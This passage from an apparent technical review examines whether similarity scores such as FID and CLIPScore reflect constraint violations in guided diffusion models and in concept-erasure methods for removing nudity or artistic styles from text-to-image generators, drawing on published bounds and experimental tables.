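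A more general version covers all violations, if the evaluator knows how many reference examples come close to violating the property:

generator's violation rate ≤ share of reference examples within r of a violation + W₂²/r².

A wide margin makes the second term small but usually increases the first. If many real examples lie right next to the boundary, no choice of r gives a useful bound.

Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein (2026), in *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation*, face the same restriction in studying classifiers trained on a mixture of real and generated data. They use the Wasserstein distance for each class to bound the change in a classifier's average loss, but they must assume that the loss changes gradually with the input. A yes-or-no violation jumps from 0 to 1, so an evaluator can replace the jump with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance r. The ramp's slope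 is 1/r, and by their argument the share of outputs that miss by r or more is then at most W₁/r, where W₁ is the ordinary Wasserstein distance.

Wasserstein distance is also hard to estimate in high dimensions. *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust* (Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl, 2023) cites a general result that the error from n samples shrinks only as n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. In 20 dimensions, halving the error takes about a million times as many samples. Real images probably vary in fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, which would reduce the number of samples needed, but it is hard to know by how much. *MIND* explains that FID needs fewer samples and less computation because it fits a Gaussian to each set of features. FID would be impractical without this simplification, but because of it, a small FID doesn't bound the true distance.

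For conditional generators, a small average distance doesn't guarantee a small distance for every condition. Suppose the conditions are class labels and the average distance over all requests is 0.0001. If one label accounts for one request in 1,000, the distance for that label can be as large as 0.1.

Altekrüger and colleagues prove a bound for continuous conditions, such as noisy measurements from which a generator reconstructs the original object. If the average W₁ distance is at most ε and each condition consists of n numbers, the distance for one particular condition is at most

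Cε^(1/(n+1)).

They assume that both the correct distribution and the generator's distribution change smoothly with the condition. A generator that does badly on one condition must then also do fairly badly on neighbouring conditions, which raises the average. The constant C is larger for rare conditions.

This bound is weak even for fairly simple conditions. With n = 9 and an average distance of 0.0001, it is about 0.4C. Text prompts don't fit the assumption well, because adding the word "no" to a long prompt can reverse what the picture should contain.

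### What theory guarantees about guided sampling

Guo and colleagues derive bounds in both distances for a diffusion model with guidance. The property defines a set S of acceptable outputs, and the target is the distribution of real data restricted to S. A real example belongs to S with probability at least ρ. As before, h is the probability that the current noisy state will end in an acceptable output, and the sampler follows an estimate of the slope of log h.

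Their total variation bound (Theorem 4.4) has three main assumptions:

- The pretrained network's estimate of the direction that makes a noisy image more probable has a root-mean-square error of at most ε at every time.
- The guidance estimate differs from the true slope of log h by at most η at every point and every time.
- The probability ρ is greater than zero.

The total variation distance between the sampler's outputs and the target is then at most

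(3/2ρ) D₀ + (3ε/2ρ + η) √(T/2).

T is the length of the noising process. D₀ is the total variation distance between fully noised real data and the pure noise the sampler starts from.

The factor 1/ρ appears because restricting a distribution to S means dividing by the probability of S. Suppose one real example in 1,000 satisfies the constraint, and the unguided model is within 0.0001 of the real data in total variation. That error could be a tenth of the probability of S, and the bound on the error after restriction is 0.15. With an unguided error of 0.001, the bound is 1.5, which is useless because total variation can't exceed 1.

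For violations alone, the situation is better than the theorem suggests. The 1/ρ terms measure how far the pretrained model, restricted to S, is from real data in S. But the restricted model never leaves S, however unrealistic its outputs are. The sampler's violation rate is therefore at most its total variation distance from this restricted model, and Guo and colleagues bound that distance in a separate lemma by

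ηg√T/2,

where g is the largest noise strength. This bound doesn't contain ρ. It also shows that the theorem needs a small correction: the theorem has η√(T/2) and leaves out g, which is valid only if g is at most √2.

The proof of the lemma also supports a stronger conclusion, which Guo and colleagues don't draw. They first show that the KL divergence of the sampler from the restricted model is at most g²η²T/2. If one distribution never violates a property and another violates it at rate V, the divergence between them is at least −ln(1 − V). Combining the two gives

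V ≤ 1 − exp(−g²η²T/2).

With g = T = 1 and η = 0.01, the lemma bounds the violation rate at 0.5%, while this version bounds it at about 0.005%, or one output in 20,000.

Neither version is a practical certificate, because η is hard to check. Just before sampling ends, the correct push towards S becomes enormous at points outside S, so a network with bounded outputs can't be accurate everywhere. Guo and colleagues note in a footnote that a small average squared error along guided paths would be enough for the proof. But their method trains on unguided paths, and if ρ is 0.001, only about one in 1,000 of those ends in S. They conjecture that a flexible enough network would learn the slope accurately at every point anyway.

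The bounds also describe a sampler that runs in continuous time, whereas a real one takes a limited number of steps. The lemma's proof ignores the fact that the restricted model starts from noise weighted towards S, while the actual sampler starts from ordinary noise. This difference probably matters little when the noising process is long, but a complete bound would need an extra term for it.

The Wasserstein bound (Theorem 4.6) is

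W₂ ≤ e^(−ΛT) W₀ + C(ε + η + γ).

W₀ is the 2-Wasserstein counterpart of D₀, and Λ is the rate at which the sampling process pulls nearby paths together. The new error γ measures how differently the true and learned processes respond to small changes in the noisy image. C doesn't depend on T.

The assumptions are much stronger than for total variation. The error bounds ε and η must hold at every point, and the data must be strongly log-concave at every noise level, which roughly means their distribution has a single peak at least as sharply curved as some bell curve. That rules out data with separate clusters, such as photographs of cats and dogs. Further assumptions limit how fast the slope of log h grows near the end of sampling and how strongly the process amplifies small changes.

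Guo and colleagues assume that h itself is strongly log-concave, with the same minimum curvature at all times. This can't hold as written, because h approaches 1 throughout the interior of S as sampling ends, so log h becomes flat there. The proof seems to work with ordinary log-concavity, which allows flat regions, as long as the other terms keep Λ positive.

Guo and colleagues emphasise that this bound, unlike the one for total variation, doesn't scale with 1/ρ, and they conclude that Wasserstein distance is better suited to rare constraints. However, C still depends on how rare the constraint is. They assume that the average of h^(−3/2) along correctly guided paths is at most some number K. By Jensen's inequality, K must be at least ρ^(−3/2), and the proof includes the square root of K in C. For ρ = 0.001, that square root is at least 178, which is better than the 1/ρ factor of 1,000 but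 still far from independent of ρ.

A bound on W₂ also requires a margin, so it can't establish that a constraint holds exactly. For a learned h, both theorems show only that the output distribution is close to the target distribution, not that a hard constraint holds.

### A perfect match copies the reference set's violations

Every bound based on a distance also depends on the reference set. If one reference picture in 1,000 is unsafe, a generator that matches the reference distribution perfectly returns an unsafe picture once in 1,000. A generator that never returns an unsafe picture has a total variation distance of at least 0.001 from the reference distribution, so the safer generator gets the worse score. Priami makes a similar point about code-writing systems, where a replacement part that closely matches the original "may reproduce its errors".

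Filtering the reference set first removes only the violations that the checker detects. Suppose a collection of a million photographs includes 10,000 unsafe ones, and a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. The filtered collection contains 1,000 unsafe photographs and 980,100 safe ones, a violation rate of about 0.1%. A generator with a perfect score against this collection would have the same violation rate. If the evaluator then tested the generator with the same classifier, the measured rate would be zero, because the classifier misses every unsafe photograph left in the collection.

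## Do the scores move when the violation rate does?

Calculations show that a generator can have a good FID and still produce many violations. Several groups have also measured scores and violations on the same generators. In their experiments, the scores often improve when a generator goes from usually breaking its condition to usually obeying it. Once most outputs comply, FID often gets worse as the remaining violations disappear. For an exact constraint, such as a fixed total brightness, the scores hardly change when the violation rate falls from nearly 100% to zero.

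### Similar scores at violation rates of 0% and 99.9%

*Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* compares a plain diffusion model with a constrained one in its brightness experiments. Both were trained on photographs whose pixel values add up to a fixed total. The plain model's images need not have that total, but the constrained model draws its final result only from images that do. The researchers generated images with DDPM, which takes 1,000 steps, and with the faster DDIM, and computed the scores on 50,000 images.

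| Dataset and sampler | FID: plain | FID: constrained | IS: plain | IS: constrained | Violation rate: plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDPM | 4.173 | 3.811 | 9.278 | 9.223 | 99.9% |
| CelebA (faces), DDPM | 10.345 | 10.193 | 2.358 | 2.360 | 99.9% |
| LSUN Church, DDPM | 4.945 | 4.779 | 2.460 | 2.471 | 100% |
| LSUN Cat, DDPM | 12.913 | 12.489 | 4.705 | 4.711 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | 8.123 | 7.972 | 8.646 | 8.585 | 100% |
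| CelebA (faces), DDIM | 12.417 | 12.389 | 2.366 | 2.367 | 99.9% |
| LSUN Church, DDIM | 6.702 | 6.557 | 2.584 | 2.596 | 99.99% |
| LSUN Cat, DDIM | 18.958 | 18.902 | 4.849 | 4.857 | 99.99% |

The constrained model's violation rate was zero in every row. Its FID was also lower in every row, so the constraint probably improves FID slightly. But five of the eight improvements are under 3%, and only the first is larger than the 3–4% gap that Dufour and colleagues recommend for comparing single training runs. On CIFAR-10, IS was slightly worse with the constraint.

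The choice of sampler affected the scores much more than the constraint did. On CIFAR-10, the plain model with DDPM violated the constraint 99.9% of the time but had a better FID (4.173) than the constrained model with DDIM (7.972), which never violated it. The plain model also had the better IS, so a developer choosing between the two by either score would pick it.

Another experiment compared ten ways of placing four constrained steps within DDIM sampling. In three of them, all four steps came near the start, and 99.99% of the images violated the constraint. Their FIDs were between 7.999 and 8.092. The other seven had no violations and FIDs between 7.823 and 8.061, so the two ranges overlap. One of the three failing schedules had the highest IS of all ten.

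### How large were the misses?

Any error, however small, violates an equality constraint. An image whose total brightness is off by one part in a million fails just as one that is twice as bright as it should be does. The published tables give the share of images that fail, but not the size of the errors or the tolerance of the check.

The same paper's tests on handwritten digits suggest that the check allowed some error, at least there. The researchers scaled each image's pixel values to add up to 100 and trained three variational autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images. Without a constraint, only 29–38% of the reconstructions failed the check. If the check had allowed no error, almost all of them should have failed, because a sum of hundreds of continuous values almost never equals exactly 100.

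Saving images in the usual file format raises a similar problem, because it rounds each pixel value to one of 256 levels. A colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and their rounding errors typically add up to about 9 levels. Most of the constrained model's saved images would therefore fail an exact check too, although their average brightness would be wrong by only about a hundredth of a level. The zero violation rate was presumably measured before rounding or with some tolerance.

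The plain model's misses may have been too small to see, in which case it is reasonable that a measure of visual resemblance doesn't reflect them. But for some rules every miss matters, such as the rule that the charges in a crystal must add up to zero. A good FID would be no more informative about that rule than it is about brightness.

### Discarding the violations

A more direct test is to discard every failing output from one generator and recompute the score. Jaiswal and Farooque did this for two yes-or-no checks on CIFAR-10 images. The red-pixel check passes an image if more than 5% of its pixels are clearly redder than they are green or blue. The upper-luminance check passes an image if its top half is sufficiently brighter than its bottom half. Unguided images passed the red-pixel check 30.8% of the time and the upper-luminance check 22.5% of the time.

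Nearly 70% of the generated images failed the red-pixel check. Discarding them improved constraint-conditional FID, which uses only reference images that pass, from 54.0 to 48.4, or by about a tenth. For upper luminance, discarding the failures improved the score much more, from 69.9 to 42.4. Each FID comes from 1,000 images, so sampling error inflates all of them, but it affects both scores in each comparison about equally.

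Ordinary FID against the full test set got worse in both cases, rising from 42.5 to 58.2 for the red-pixel check and to 51.6 for the upper-luminance check. Most test images fail these checks, so a generator that always passes them resembles the test set less.

### Changing only how guidance is shared among images

Jaiswal and Farooque also found a way to change the violation rate a great deal while leaving FID almost unchanged. Standard classifier guidance generally pushes a half-finished image harder towards the condition if the image is unlikely to pass the check than if it is already likely to pass.

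The researchers first measured the average push at each sampling step. They then reran the sampler, giving every image a push of exactly that size in the direction indicated by the same classifier. This kept the average push at each step the same and changed only how it was distributed among the images. They repeated the comparison with three classifiers trained from different random seeds.

| Check | Classifier | Satisfaction: standard | Satisfaction: equal pushes | Constraint-conditional FID: standard | Constraint-conditional FID: equal pushes |
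|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-pixel | 1 | 99.0% | 80.6% | 52.60 | 51.85 |
| Red-pixel | 2 | 98.2% | 79.7% | 53.25 | 53.04 |
| Red-pixel | 3 | 98.5% | 80.8% | 53.21 | 53.34 |
| Upper luminance | 1 | 99.7% | 82.5% | 39.61 | 40.73 |
| Upper luminance | 2 | 98.5% | 81.2% | 39.49 | 40.29 |
| Upper luminance | 3 | 99.7% | 82.7% | 39.55 | 40.32 |

In the first row, the violation rate rises from 1.0% to 19.4% while FID improves slightly. In the other rows, violations also become at least ten times as common, and FID never changes by more than 3%. With 1,000 images per run, a satisfaction rate near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so chance can't explain a fall of 17 or 18 points.

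A third version kept the same average push but gave more of it to the images the classifier rated least likely to pass. With the first classifier, this raised red-pixel satisfaction from 80.6% to 89.0%, with an FID of 53.06. The version with the most violations had the best FID of the three.

In 26 other configurations of the test, equal pushes lowered the satisfaction rate every time, by 1.1 to 22.4 points. These configurations varied the check, guidance strength, number of sampling steps and estimator, and one used molecules. The size of a change in FID was a poor guide to the size of the change in violations. For a check on low colour saturation, satisfaction fell from 92.0% to 73.5% while FID went from 44.0 to 43.9. When the condition was "ship" and guidance was weak, satisfaction fell only from 54.9% to 51.0%, but FID rose from 51.2 to 55.6.

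### Stronger guidance

In 2022, *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* reported the best FID with weak guidance and the best IS with strong guidance. This became the standard picture of a trade-off between variety and fidelity. However, it only compares the two scores and doesn't count how many images showed the requested class.

Jaiswal and Farooque report such a count for their own guidance method. The table shows how the satisfaction rate and constraint-conditional FID changed with the guidance scale. For "ship", a separately trained classifier judged the images.

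| Guidance scale | Red-pixel: satisfaction | Red-pixel: FID | Low saturation: satisfaction | Low saturation: FID | Ship: satisfaction | Ship: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3% | 54.0 | 16.8% | 63.0 | 7.2% | 140.4 |
| 2 | 97.2% | 48.8 | 75.2% | 43.4 | 50.2% | 52.7 |
| 5 | 100.0% | 58.2 | 95.9% | 45.9 | 75.9% | 41.5 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 75.1 | 99.5% | 61.1 | 84.6% | 42.6 |
| 15 | 100.0% | 93.1 | 99.9% | 73.2 | 87.5% | 44.0 |

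At first, satisfaction and FID improve together. The improvement is largest for "ship", probably because Inception-v3 learned to distinguish kinds of objects, so its features differ strongly between ships and other things. Later, satisfaction keeps rising but FID gets worse because the images become less varied.

A developer who picked the scale with the lowest FID would accept violation rates of 2.8%, 24.8% and 24.1% for the three conditions. For low saturation, raising the scale from 2 to 5 would cut violations from 24.8% to 4.1% and raise FID by only 2.5. Generators with very different failure rates can also have similar FIDs. In the low-saturation columns, an unguided generator that fails 83.2% of the time scores 63.0, and one that fails 0.5% of the time scores 61.1.

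Ordinary FID is not useful here because it was lowest without guidance for all three conditions and rose with every increase in the guidance scale, reaching 115.4 for the red-pixel check and 139.5 for "ship".

FID can also worsen sharply for reasons unrelated to the condition. With standard classifier guidance at a scale of 2, cutting the sampler from 1,000 steps to 100 raised constraint-conditional FID on the red-pixel check from 52.60 to 111.2, and cutting it to 50 steps raised it to 156.6. The satisfaction rate, which is the share of images with enough red pixels, rose slightly from 99.0% to 99.7% and then 100.0%.

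### Full satisfaction with poor images

A satisfaction rate can be just as misleading on its own. Some guidance methods rescale every push to a fixed length, so they push hard even at the start, when the image is almost pure noise and the classifier can extract very little information from it. When Jaiswal and Farooque used this normalised guidance at a scale of 5, every image passed the red-pixel check, as with standard guidance, but constraint-conditional FID was 187.0, compared with 62.8 for standard guidance. Most of the normalised-guidance images showed a small object in a red field.

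The other three checks showed the same pattern. Satisfaction was 100.0% with normalised guidance and at least 99.5% with standard guidance, but FID was about twice as high with normalised guidance (81.4, 96.9 and 101.6, against 43.4, 52.5 and 48.6). For upper luminance, the images collapsed into scenes of aircraft above dark ground. FID is useful in these cases because it reveals a failure that the checker can't detect.

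The gap of 187.0 to 62.8 exaggerates the difference between the two methods, because normalised guidance is much stronger at the same nominal scale. At a scale of 1, normalised guidance had a satisfaction rate of 95.1% and an FID of 61.7. The researchers' own method was still better, with 97.7% and 50.6 at a scale of 2, but by a much smaller margin.

The digit experiments in *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* show a similar problem without guidance. Two methods brought the violation rate to zero. One adjusted the pixels of a finished image until they had the right sum, and the other built the constraint into the distribution from which the model samples. Adjusting the pixels raised the average reconstruction error from the unconstrained model's 15.00 to 37.11, while building in the constraint lowered it to 12.79.

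Jung, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints*, train a model to generate points inside a ring, then add a constraint that allows only a small region. One method, projection, moves each half-finished point to the nearest allowed position at every step. All 64 of its points satisfied the constraint, but 31 were far outside the ring. With Jung and colleagues' own method, 60 of 64 points satisfied the constraint and stayed inside the ring.

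Which of these is better depends on how serious a violation is. If a violation means a robot hitting a person, four failures in 64 is far too many, and the stray points may be acceptable. If an engineer will check every output anyway, 60 usable points are better than 33.

### The reference set can reverse the result

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, whether FID improved with the pass rate depended on the reference set. When Jaiswal and Farooque's greyscale guidance raised the pass rate from 7.2% to 60.0%, FID improved from 109.9 to 98.2 against greyscale photographs but worsened from 88.9 to 93.5 against ordinary photographs. The average CLIP score barely moved (26.19 to 25.96, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match), which makes sense because the prompts did not include the greyscale requirement.

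Even with the greyscale reference set, FID doesn't reliably rank the settings. Normalised guidance had the same FID, 101.1, at scales of 20, 35 and 50, but satisfaction rates of 56.2%, 43.1% and 34.1%.

The logical form of a condition can matter too. In *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models*, Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues (2026) guided a face generator towards combinations of two attributes, blond hair and sex, and checked the results with a classifier. They compared a simple method that combines the attributes using fixed weights with their own method, which adjusts the weights during sampling. The two methods are identical when the attributes are joined by "and".

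| Condition | Satisfaction: unguided | Satisfaction: fixed weights | Satisfaction: adjusted weights | FID: unguided | FID: fixed weights | FID: adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | 21% | 63% | 63% | 21.60 | 19.02 | 19.02 |
| Or | 75% | 93% | 97% | 21.60 | 17.11 | 18.47 |
| Not | 52% | 80% with adjusted weights, 75% with fixed | | 21.60 | 32.87 | 23.61 |

For "and", guidance improves both FID and the satisfaction rate. For "not", it raises satisfaction but makes FID worse than with no guidance, which is unfortunate because many safety rules, such as "no nudity", take this form. Between the two guided methods, the one with the better FID satisfies "not" more often but "or" less often.

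Zampini, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models*, found the same conflict when they tried to keep a copyrighted character out of generated images. They trained the generator on images of two cartoon mice, Jerry and Mickey Mouse, and treated Mickey as forbidden. An ordinary conditional model produced Mickey 33% of the time despite conditioning against it. Their method, which uses a classifier to steer early sampling steps towards Jerry, reduced this to 10%, but FID rose from 61.2 to 65.1. If the reference images included both mice, as the training images did, removing one would by itself make FID worse.

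### Engineering designs and robot paths

Engineers often need outputs that meet a numerical target, and resemblance to existing designs is a weak substitute. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (2023) criticises relying on similarity scores in engineering design, proposes metrics suited to design problems, and applies them to three generators of bicycle frames. A frame could match real ones in nearly every dimension and still be useless because two of its tubes don't meet.

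Zampini and colleagues found that a model can score well on FID and still miss a numerical target. They generated microscope images of materials with a requested porosity, which a program can check by counting dark pixels. A text-to-image model that received the target in its prompt had an average FID of 10.8, which they describe as excellent adherence to the training distribution, but only 31.6% of its images came within 10% of the requested porosity. An earlier method that corrects the porosity at every sampling step had an FID more than twice as high, so ranking by FID would place it below the model that usually missed the target.

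A constraint-conditional FID would not always be possible for this task. The dataset has few images with high porosity and none for some targets, so those targets would have no real images to compare the generated ones with. Counting dark pixels works for any target because it doesn't require real images for comparison.

In a second task, the researchers generated structures that should respond to compression in a specified way and checked them with a physics simulator. An ordinary conditional model and an earlier specialised model had similar mean squared errors against the target response (7.1 and 6.4), but 55% of the first model's shapes were physically invalid, compared with 20% of the second's. Even a direct measurement of one requirement can therefore be a poor guide to another. Zampini and colleagues' method, which runs the simulator during sampling, reduced the error to 1.4 and the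 share of invalid shapes to 5%.

In robotics, constraints can also change after training. Jung and colleagues trained a planner to steer through a maze and then thickened the walls. Some routes in the training data would now hit a wall, so a planner that reproduced the data perfectly would sometimes collide. As the walls got thicker, the original planner reached its goal safely less often.

Adding a safety filter, which overrides dangerous moves, prevented all violations in these simulations, so the violation rate no longer distinguished the methods. Their usefulness still differed. When the filter acted only after the planner had chosen a route, the robot reached its goal in 90% of runs and the filter intervened in 52% of time steps. When the planner took the filter into account while generating the route, the robot reached its goal in 94% of runs and the filter intervened in 24% of time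 steps. With a less capable backup manoeuvre, the gap in success widened to 60% for the first method and 88% for the second.

Jung and colleagues also found a case in which similarity to the real distribution and constraint satisfaction improve for the same reason. Their sampler checks constraints on a prediction of the finished output, and extra denoising steps improve that prediction. In the ring example, extra steps brought the points closer to the real distribution and reduced violations. In a cluttered robot task, going from no extra steps to ten raised the rate of safe success from 1% to 73%.

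A similarity score would probably have tracked safety well across those versions of the sampler, because a single change improved both similarity and safety. It would not have done so for projection, which satisfied the constraint by moving points out of the ring. So a developer who sees FID and the violation rate fall together in one project can't assume they will still do so after changing the guidance method, sampler or constraint.

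## What do the scores show about image models made to withhold unsafe content?

Concept erasure means retraining or editing a text-to-image model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, an artist's style or a celebrity's face. Some methods leave the model unchanged and steer sampling away from the concept. Models like Stable Diffusion learned from internet images and can produce nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Papers on concept erasure often report FID, CLIPScore and a count of violations for the same models, so their results show whether the scores change with the number of violations.

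### How researchers test an erased model

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe an evaluation in two parts: whether the concept is gone, and whether the model can still draw everything else. For nudity, the usual procedure has four steps:

1. The evaluator generates images from risky prompts. The standard set is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), 4,703 prompts that real users wrote and that are unusually likely to produce inappropriate images.
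2. A detector searches each image for exposed body parts, and the evaluator counts either the detections or the images that contain any. The usual detector is NudeNet, a small neural network.
3. The evaluator generates images from ordinary captions, usually from COCO.
4. The evaluator computes FID for these ordinary images, and CLIPScore, which rates how well each picture fits its caption.

*Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) lists the measures used in 20 earlier studies. CLIPScore appeared in 17 of them and FID in 14. Seven studies ran a pretrained classifier on the images to look for the erased concept, while eight relied on CLIP's image-text similarity to judge whether it was gone. Kim and Qi define "Erasure Success Rate" as the share of images that still show the concept, so lower is better, but three of the 20 studies use almost the same name for the share that don't show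 it.

The procedure has changed little since then. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) reports a detection rate, FID and CLIPScore for a newer type of image generator. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) combines NudeNet with CLIPScore.

### FID as a test of retained ability

COCO's everyday captions rarely describe nudity, so the images generated from them contain few violations whether or not the erasure worked. In principle, a method could remove nudity from every I2P image, or from none, without changing any COCO image, and FID would be the same in both cases.

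FID is still useful for catching models that avoid violations by producing poor images. In an example from *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), using an earlier method called MACE to erase seven kinds of harmful content at once reduced the share of I2P images that a detector flagged from 35.6% to 5.8%. But CLIPScore on ordinary captions also fell, from 30.97 to 21.66 (out of 100), and FID was 56.33, compared with 12.11 for the method the paper proposes.

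Those FIDs compare the erased model's images with the original model's images, not with photographs. This is a sensible way to look for side effects, but an unchanged model would get the best possible score. If both models used the same prompts and starting noise, its FID would be exactly zero, however much nudity it produced. Fuchi and Takagi found four studies that computed FID against the original model's images. *SPEED* (2025) does so for concepts similar to the erased one, and *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) makes the same comparison with CMMD.

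Chen, Guo and colleagues also tested methods for erasing sexual content alone, using the 931 I2P prompts tagged "sexual". The table shows the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six of the nine methods.

| Model | Images with nudity, according to NudeNet | FID against the original's images | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.69% | – | 30.97 |
| ESD | 31.15% | 12.18 | 31.21 |
| SPM | 12.57% | 10.50 | 30.85 |
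| UCE | 8.16% | 13.64 | 30.92 |
| MACE | 7.09% | 17.44 | 28.84 |
| RECE | 6.34% | 14.21 | 30.79 |
| TRCE | 1.29% | 12.08 | 30.71 |

ESD and TRCE have almost the same FID, and ESD has the better CLIPScore. But NudeNet flagged 290 of the 931 images from the ESD model and 12 from the TRCE model. Across all nine methods, the rank correlation between FID and the nudity rate is about −0.2. If anything, models with a better FID produced slightly more nudity, but nine methods are too few to establish a trend.

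In *ActErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all 4,703 I2P prompts and computed FID and CLIPScore on images generated from 30,000 COCO captions. They counted exposed body parts, so one image can contribute several detections.

| Model | Exposed body parts detected | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 665 | 17.00 | 31.38 |
| AdaVD | 582 | 163.12 | 14.96 |
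| UCE | 182 | 17.52 | 31.35 |
| ESD | 123 | 18.23 | 31.03 |
| ConceptPrune | 33 | 17.50 | 30.32 |
| TRCE | 18 | 17.16 | 30.93 |
| STEREO | 9 | 25.96 | 29.02 |
| ActErase | 6 | 16.65 | 30.42 |

The original model has the best CLIPScore and the second-best FID. UCE and ConceptPrune differ by only 0.02 in FID, but UCE has more than five times as many detections. FID does show that AdaVD's images were damaged so badly that a faulty set-up seems possible. It also distinguishes STEREO from ActErase, though both had similarly few detections.

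ESD removed about 10% of the flagged images in the first study and 82% of the detections in the second. The studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion, prompts and counting methods, but a gap this wide probably also reflects how each group configured ESD.

### The best FID went with the least erasure

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, each set to remove nudity, violence and horror together. They measured the share of unsafe images removed,

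(N₀ − N)/N₀,

where N₀ is the number of unsafe images from the original model and N is the number after erasure. A model that answers questions about pictures decided which images were unsafe. FID and CLIPScore came from 10,000 COCO captions. The table shows three methods, one of them at three strengths.

| Method | Unsafe I2P images removed | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.4% | 17.77 | 24.70 |
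| SLD, medium | 60.0% | 24.02 | 25.47 |
| SLD, strong | 81.5% | 27.72 | 24.66 |
| SLD, maximum | 91.8% | 33.43 | 23.75 |
| MACE | 33.1% | 51.24 | 16.39 |

ESD-u had the best FID of all the methods but removed the smallest share of unsafe images. On different prompts, taken from the internet forum 4chan, it produced slightly more unsafe images than the original model. Each increase in SLD's strength removed more unsafe images and made FID worse. MACE had the worst FID but removed only a third of the unsafe images, so a poor FID doesn't show that a method removed much unsafe content.

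This may be unfair to ESD-u, because the researchers used the settings from the original papers for all three concepts at once, and they suggest that methods which retrain the model depend on settings chosen for each concept. Even so, an evaluator who saw only the FIDs would have ranked ESD-u first.

The share of unsafe images removed can also make a model seem safer than it is. Human annotators judged 41% of the original model's I2P images unsafe. If the automatic judge's labels matched theirs, SLD at maximum strength would still produce an unsafe image for about 3.4% of the prompts, or roughly 160 of the 4,703.

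### Prompts that name the concept and prompts that imply it

Chen, Chen and colleagues used a toxicity classifier, which rated only 1.5% of the I2P prompts as highly toxic, yet the annotators found nudity in 15.5% of the resulting images. A test that used only prompts containing words like "naked" would therefore miss many of the prompts that produce nudity. All 500 of the 4chan prompts were highly toxic, but only 23% of their images were unsafe, perhaps because many of the prompts were opinions with little to draw.

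In *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their method, ErasePro, on both kinds of prompt. When prompts named nudity, CLIP classified none of the 200 images as showing it. On the I2P prompts, which may only imply nudity, NudeNet found 224 exposed body parts with a weaker version of the method and 180 with a stronger one, compared with 1,234 for the original model. The second test used a modified ErasePro and a different checker, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but a perfect result on explicit prompts didn't guarantee one on I2P.

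FID on COCO was 26.06 for the original model, 27.33 for the weaker version and 29.64 for the stronger one. Choosing the lowest FID would again mean choosing the model that generated the most nudity.

Fuchi and Takagi found a larger contrast with artistic styles. They erased Van Gogh's style with 11 methods and scored each from 0, meaning the checkers found the style in every image, to 1. Every method scored about 0.94 or higher on prompts that named the style. However, seven scored 0 on prompts that had brought out the style in the original model without naming it, such as one describing a "swirling starry night". All seven kept at least 98% of the original model's CLIPScore on ordinary captions, so these failures couldn't be detected from that score.

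Researchers have also recovered erased concepts with specially designed prompts.

### Combining erasure and image quality in one number

Some papers merge the results into a composite score. *FADE* (2025) uses a harmonic mean,

H = 2EF/(E + F),

where E is the share of images in which a classifier doesn't find the erased concept, and F is an average of two terms that compare CLIPScore and FID with the original model's values. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same score.

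If either E or F is zero, H is zero, so a method can't make up for total failure at one task by doing well at the other. But when both are high, H behaves much like an ordinary average. For example, a method that still shows the concept in 10% of images and has an F of 0.95 would score 0.924, while one that never shows it and has an F of 0.86 would score 0.925. Most readers would treat these scores as a tie.

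When E and F are both close to 1, one extra violation per 100 risky prompts lowers E by 0.01, and F must rise by 0.01 to compensate. CLIPScore makes up half of F, so a 2% improvement in CLIPScore is enough, for example from 30.9 to 31.5. A slightly better match to ordinary captions seems a poor reason to accept an extra nude image.

Fuchi and Takagi calculate an overall score by multiplying four scores and taking the fourth root. One score covers prompts that name the concept, another covers prompts that imply it, and the other two measure how much of the original CLIPScore and CMMD the model retains. For artistic styles, a method called FMN scored only 0.190 on implied prompts but 0.654 overall, because its other three scores were above 0.97. Another method, SDD, had the highest score on implied prompts, 0.578, but scored zero overall because its CMMD had at least doubled.

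Ranking SDD last is reasonable for a general-purpose image generator, since SDD had also lost about two thirds of its CLIPScore. But a composite score doesn't show which task a method failed at. A developer with a safety requirement would do better to set a maximum violation rate first, then use FID and CLIPScore to choose among the models that meet it.

The two retained-ability scores also barely distinguished the methods. Ten of the 11 methods scored above 0.8 on both measures in every category, and mostly above 0.95. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that CLIPScore and FID or CMMD don't effectively distinguish between erasure methods.

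### What NudeNet counts and what it misses

NudeNet labels each body part it detects and assigns a confidence between 0 and 1, and the evaluator counts detections above a threshold. Chen, Guo and colleagues chose 0.45 to make the detector more sensitive, while *SHIFT* (2026) uses 0.6. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses 0.45 for one image generator and 0.6 for another, to match earlier papers. It also counts four kinds of body part on one benchmark and six on others. These differences often make comparisons between papers meaningless, though comparisons within one table can still be fair.

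Many papers also count armpits, bellies and feet. *SHIFT* labels an I2P image inappropriate if NudeNet finds any of nine exposed body parts, including feet, so a picture of someone barefoot could be labeled inappropriate.

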